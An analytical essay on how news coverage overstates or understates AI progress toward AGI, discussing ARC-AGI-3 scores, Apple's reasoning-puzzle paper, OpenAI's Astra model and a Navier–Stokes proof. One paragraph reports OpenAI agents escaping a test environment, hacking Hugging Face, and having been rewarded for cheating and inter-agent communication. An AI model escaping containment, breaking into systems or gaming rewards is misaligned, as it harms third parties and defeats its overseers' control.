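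OpenAI also had an interest, because it was preparing a public share offering that could value it at $850 billion, according to Kagi News. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, as Information Age reports. If he is right, journalists who repeat the term without defining it are helping to promote AI companies.

The technology critic Max Read had made this argument in April 2025, in an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review (*Q&A*, 2025). Read thinks AGI has no accepted, measurable definition, and that journalists who treat it as imminent help people in the industry raise money. He wanted reporters to drop the term and describe what AI systems do. One of his examples is out of date, because OpenAI can no longer end its obligations to Microsoft by declaring AGI. But the planned flotation gave the company another reason to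 want excitement about AGI.

Huang and Brockman know a great deal about these systems, and Brockman had used Astra before almost anyone outside OpenAI. Their claims could be true despite their financial interest, but that interest is a reason to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on their word. ARC Prize's tests provided some, and it supported the claim of a large advance in learning unfamiliar games, but not the claim that "AGI has arrived".

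### When early excitement proves right

Some journalists think understating AI progress is the greater danger. In early 2025 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein wrote that people from AI companies and government kept telling him that AGI would arrive in two or three years. His colleague Kevin Roose thought that most people underestimated what was happening, and the technology journalist Casey Newton warned that sceptics played down AI's abilities at their own risk. CJR describes their articles as a call for attention, especially from other journalists and policymakers.

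Much of this has held up. Models have since gone from failing at simple unfamiliar games to playing them more efficiently than people, and they have helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Someone who followed Roose's advice in 2025 was better prepared for 2026 than someone who assumed progress would soon stall. The AGI forecast hasn't failed either, since three years from Klein's article is early 2028.

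But Read was right that it was a mistake to imagine a moment when everybody would wake up and agree that AGI had arrived. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had originally expected such a moment and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". So Read was right that AGI was a poor way to report progress, even though the enthusiasts were right about its speed.

Much of what the 1958 report predicted eventually came true, but decades late. Machines can now walk, talk, see and write, and most of the systems that do these things use neural networks, which descend partly from the perceptron. They also recognise faces and translate speech, as the Navy predicted. But the Navy promised a machine that could read and write within about a year, for $100,000, so its forecast was a poor guide for anyone making plans at the time.

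A better argument for early alarm is that being unprepared can cost far more than preparing for something that doesn't happen. Suppose preparation costs $1 million and prevents a $20 million loss if AGI arrives. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of arrival is above 5%. A journalist who thinks the chance is 10% has a good reason to put the story on the front page.

That journalist can also print the 10% figure. The argument justifies covering an uncertain event early and prominently, but not reporting that it has already happened. Exaggeration even weakens the warning. If an editor announced AGI at every major launch, one announcement might eventually be true, but readers couldn't tell it from the others.

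## How reports understate progress toward AGI

A report understates progress when it claims less than the evidence available at publication supports. Journalists who have read too many premature announcements can make this mistake. Later events don't count against a report. A reporter who wrote in August 2026 that nobody had solved the Navier–Stokes problem was right, even though OpenAI announced a proof on September 8.

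Someone who quotes that August article in October to show what AI can't do is understating progress. The reporter who wrote it wasn't, because the article was accurate when it was published and the new evidence came later. A forecast that turns out wrong understates progress only if the forecaster ignored evidence that was available at the time.

### Scores below 1%

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026, it summed up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The next day, in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, Harvey (2026) compared the games to a new app that people figure out in two minutes without instructions, and wrote, "Turns out AI can’t do that. At all." The scores were real, but they didn't support this conclusion. ARC Prize designed its games to be unlike anything a model had seen, whereas a new app usually resembles thousands of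 older ones.

Some of the coverage also overstated how well people did. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* said that humans "ace it easily" and used a game called vc33 as its example. ARC Prize lists ten people who tried vc33. Six finished it, and one completed no levels, the same result as every commercial model. ARC Prize deserves much of the blame, because its slogan hid how many people had failed.

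The Decoder was more careful, attributing to ARC-AGI-3's creators the view that the scores showed how far AI was from human-like adaptability. But a score can't measure how much more time or research a model would need to match people. The benchmark squares efficiency, so a model that finished every level with five times as many actions as people would score only 4%. A score near zero could mean that a model lacks many abilities or just one. In July, OpenAI traced the low scores partly to two settings in the harness.

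There was also evidence in March that low scores could rise quickly. Models had first shown promise on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024 and passed 90% by the end of 2025. The Decoder reported that the first two versions were effectively saturated. Stories that reported the new scores with this history were accurate, but those that treated the scores as proof that AGI was far away understated the progress already known.

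Gregory Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, made the narrower claim to Push to Talk that AGI hadn't arrived, since people could solve these problems and AI couldn't. That follows from ARC Prize's definition, under which AGI must be able to learn anything a human can. Lukas Donkers, who designed games for the benchmark, went further and said he expected only a system from "a completely new paradigm" to saturate it, probably one without transformers and perhaps without backpropagation. He doubted that a large company could do it with money and computing power.

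Astra did it less than six months later. OpenAI attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which doesn't sound like a new paradigm. Donkers had labelled his answer a personal belief and explained his reasons, so he made a bad forecast but didn't misreport anything.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people took as evidence that AI reasoning had reached a limit. The team tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles. The researchers could make each puzzle harder without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move.

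The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes

2^N − 1

moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds solved none of the hardest ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning.

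The Guardian put the paper's phrase "complete accuracy collapse" in its headline and reported that the findings raised doubts about the race to build ever more powerful systems. It quoted Gary Marcus, who found the paper devastating, and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, who thought the industry might have reached a dead end.

The best-known criticism was by Alex Lawsen, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen made three main points:

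- The longest solutions didn't fit in the space the models had for an answer, and some models said they were cutting the list of moves short.
- Some versions of the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of characters share a small boat, had no solution. The researchers had counted the models' answers to these as failures.
- When asked for a program that would print the moves, several models could handle 15 disks.

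Lawsen later explained that the paper, written with Claude, had started as a joke and contained errors. It was correct about the impossible puzzles but only partly right about space. If each move takes about ten tokens, a puzzle with 15 disks needs roughly 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 the models were allowed. But ten disks need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at around ten disks. Marcus made a similar reply to the critics.

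In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a team led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela repeated two of Apple's tests. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they worked in smaller steps. But they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs, as long as a solution existed. Apple's Tower of Hanoi result therefore largely held up, while the failure it reported on river crossings was mostly due to a fault in the test.

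Even the failure that held up could happen without a fundamental barrier. Suppose a model understands the method and gets each move right 99.5% of the time. It will complete five disks (31 moves) without a mistake about 86% of the time, eight disks about 28% of the time, and ten disks less than 1% of the time. A small, constant error rate can therefore cause a sudden drop in accuracy as disks are added, though it doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

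The experiment suggested that the tested models couldn't reliably carry out long, exact procedures by writing down every step. Some coverage presented this as a general limit on AI, even though the experiment didn't use the strongest models available. Its OpenAI model was o3-mini, although the company had released the larger o3 in April. Anyone who cites the paper as evidence about current models has to explain how such models could help produce a machine-checked proof 17 million lines long.

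### Crediting the harness for Astra's score

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web three days after Astra's launch, gave Astra's scores with both of ARC Prize's harnesses, useful information that many launch reports lacked. But the headline was wrong, because the model made a larger difference than the harness, though the harness's effect was also large. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, even with the fuller harness's memory features. Astra scored much higher on the private games without those features.

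An elaborate harness can do more, as Nvidia showed when it got Claude Opus 5 to 100%. A headline like Constantin's would have described that result more fairly.

On October 8, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers and benchmark creators had warned that Astra's record scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization rather than true general intelligence". Prompt optimization means rewriting a model's instructions until it scores better. This description is inaccurate for ARC-AGI-3. Kamradt had explained in the spring that ARC Prize didn't want to reward "human intelligence baked into the prompt", and neither of its two harnesses includes instructions on how to play.

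The researchers may have had other benchmarks in mind, since companies often choose the prompts for tests they run themselves. In its summary, Live Science also complains of "inflated lab metrics and opaque testing". The complaint about inflated metrics doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran the test, but the one about opaque testing has some basis. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the fuller harness preserves, so it can't check everything Astra used to choose its moves.

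Live Science was right that the score doesn't establish general intelligence. ARC Prize agrees, but also considers Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization". A reader who attributes the scores to clever prompts would conclude that there had been little or no such progress.

### A column about a summer of hype

On September 22, MIT Technology Review published "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype", a column by Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. They argued that words like "superintelligence" and "rogue models" make software sound superhuman and shift responsibility away from the companies that build it. According to InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), they wrote that claims about new abilities often become unconvincing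 once independent specialists check them. Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026) is a Turkish translation of the column.

One of Gebru and Bender's examples was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They reported that security experts blamed OpenAI's carelessness and neglect of basic precautions more than any independence in the models. Later evidence supports the view that OpenAI was responsible. *MIT Technology Review Recalls a TA's Encouragement, and Weighs AI's Limits* (2026) mentions an OpenAI report which found that the models had been rewarded for cheating and for communicating with each other. OpenAI had therefore trained the models to behave this way, though unintentionally.

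But who was responsible is a separate question from what the agents could do. Poor security helps explain how they got out of the test, though they still had to break into another company's systems. A company can also be negligent because it underestimates what its models can do.

Their other main example was mathematics. They wrote that mathematicians who were initially impressed by OpenAI's announcement later found the results less novel than they had seemed, and that some accused the company of plagiarism. Two weeks earlier, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) had described what was new in the Navier–Stokes proof and what wasn't.

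The general approach came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions, in layers, into one that contains a singularity, a point where the fluid starts to flow infinitely fast. Each layer used a smooth outside force to drive the fluid, but the combined force could be too irregular for the prize problem, which requires a smooth one. OpenAI's roughly 10,000 agents found a way to keep the combined force smooth, at an estimated computing cost of several million dollars.

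Gebru and Bender were right that the proof relied heavily on earlier human work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. But he was also "thrilled that the problem was solved", and a computer had checked the proof in Lean. Mathematicians often solve famous problems by supplying the last step in someone else's approach, and those problems still count as solved.

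The result did need qualifying. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains that the proof establishes statements C and D of the official formulation, and that the fluid starts at rest. A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the proof depends on an outside force and doesn't show that a singularity can form without one. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

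The accusation of plagiarism is harder to assess. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge for almost a year, and they had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and getting no answer. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. If the model learned from the drafts, OpenAI deserves less credit. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof of a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, so the drafts probably didn't contain the whole solution.

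On mathematics, then, the column understated what was known on September 22. By contrast, *1万のAIエージェントが ミレニアム懸賞問題を解決、 人間の数学者に残る役割は？* (2026), the Japanese edition of one of MIT Technology Review's own news articles, treats the problem as solved and asks what role is left for human mathematicians. People who cite the column as the magazine's view make the same kind of mistake as those who presented Greg Brockman's personal opinion about AGI as an announcement by OpenAI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November makes the column's general claim look even weaker, but Gebru and Bender couldn't have known about it.

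Critics of AI companies don't need to deny what the systems can do. Green (2026) argues in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that the trouble with hype is that it helps the industry concentrate power and resources, spread AI through the economy and limit democratic control over where the technology goes, not that it is inaccurate. That argument would be just as strong, and perhaps stronger, if every benchmark score were correct. Gebru and Bender's concerns about electricity prices and water use don't depend on how original a proof is either.

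### Arguments about words, and tests of the wrong model

Some understatement comes from disputes about terms. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since the term covers everything from protein prediction to chess programs and chatbots. This may be a good reason to use more specific words, but it isn't evidence about whether any of those technologies has improved. The same applies to the argument, in another popular MIT Technology Review article, that large language models don't reason. A reporter who won't call what Astra does "reasoning" can still report that it learned the games in fewer moves than people.

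Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney rejected the claim that Astra was AGI when she spoke to Information Age, but she accepted that it "may demonstrate remarkable new capabilities". A reporter who quoted only her rejection would leave readers thinking that she saw nothing new in Astra.

Reports also understate progress when reporters test a cheap or free model and present the results as true of "AI" in general. OpenAI made Astra available to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, so a reporter who tried the free version in September to see whether AGI had arrived would have been testing a different model. Even paying customers couldn't use the internal model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Astra's scores with the standard harness also depend heavily on how much reasoning it is allowed to do. Reviewing the product most people use is reasonable, as long as the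 review names it and doesn't present its failures as the limit of the technology.

Readers can also mistake old results for current ones. An article from March saying that top models can't reach 1% on ARC-AGI-3 was accurate, but it stays online with no note that the best score is now 100%. Studies are especially prone to this problem because they take months to run and publish, and by then the models tested may be two generations old. Reporters can reduce the problem by naming the model and the date of the test.

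In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Marisa Porto of the University of North Carolina says that follow-up reporting is missing because journalists have moved on to the next product by the time anyone can tell whether the last one worked. She is mainly concerned about untested promises, but the lack of follow-up also leaves reports of failure uncorrected. A benchmark on which every model fails makes a good headline at launch, and a later improvement may get no story. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks reporters accept developers' claims too easily and also underestimate the effects that AI already has.

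### Whether AGI is like climate change

In *The media reckons with AGI*, a prediction for 2025, Hashim feared that journalists would understate AGI as they had understated climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made warming was under way. Hashim argued that journalists then spent decades presenting the issue as an even dispute, and that the public and policymakers took it less seriously as a result. Many reporters dismissed AGI as a marketing stunt. Hashim wanted them to accept that companies were sincerely trying to build it, to devote far more resources to the subject, and to examine what AGI would mean for war, policing and inequality.

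One objection to the comparison with climate coverage is that climate scientists reached a consensus and AI researchers haven't. Climate scientists could also agree on what to measure, such as average temperatures and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. AI researchers don't agree on what AGI is, so they can look at the same model and disagree about whether AGI is decades away or already here. Giving space to both sides misled readers about climate change because one side had very little evidence. But a reporter who quotes only Brockman, who says AGI has arrived, or only Toby Walsh, who doubts it, hides a real disagreement.

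The financial interests also differ, since oil companies benefited when journalists played down the danger, while AI companies can benefit when journalists say AGI is near. Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Hashim has a smaller interest, as an editor who covers AI and the grants director of an organisation that funds AI reporting.

The objection only partly defeats Hashim's argument, which doesn't depend on a consensus that AGI is coming. He wrote that the people predicting it "could be wrong" and asked journalists to take the possibility seriously. The consensus on climate was also weaker in 1988 than it later became. The UN's climate panel first concluded in 1995 that humans had a discernible influence on the climate, so a newspaper that had waited for agreement would have delayed its coverage by at least seven years.

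The climate analogy is a good reason to cover AGI early, but it is a poor guide to how to cover it, because reporters who treated AGI like settled climate science would have to leave out most of what researchers disagree about. An uncertain storm forecast might be a closer comparison, since people want to know how likely the storm is, how bad it could be and how much the forecasters differ.

Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic takes nearly the opposite view from Hashim. He told Straight Arrow that a healthy press should concentrate on what is possible now, not on hypotheticals. This protects readers from promises that nobody can check. But what AI can do changes quickly. A reader told in March only what models could do that month would have known that they couldn't learn simple games, but would have had no warning that they could by September.
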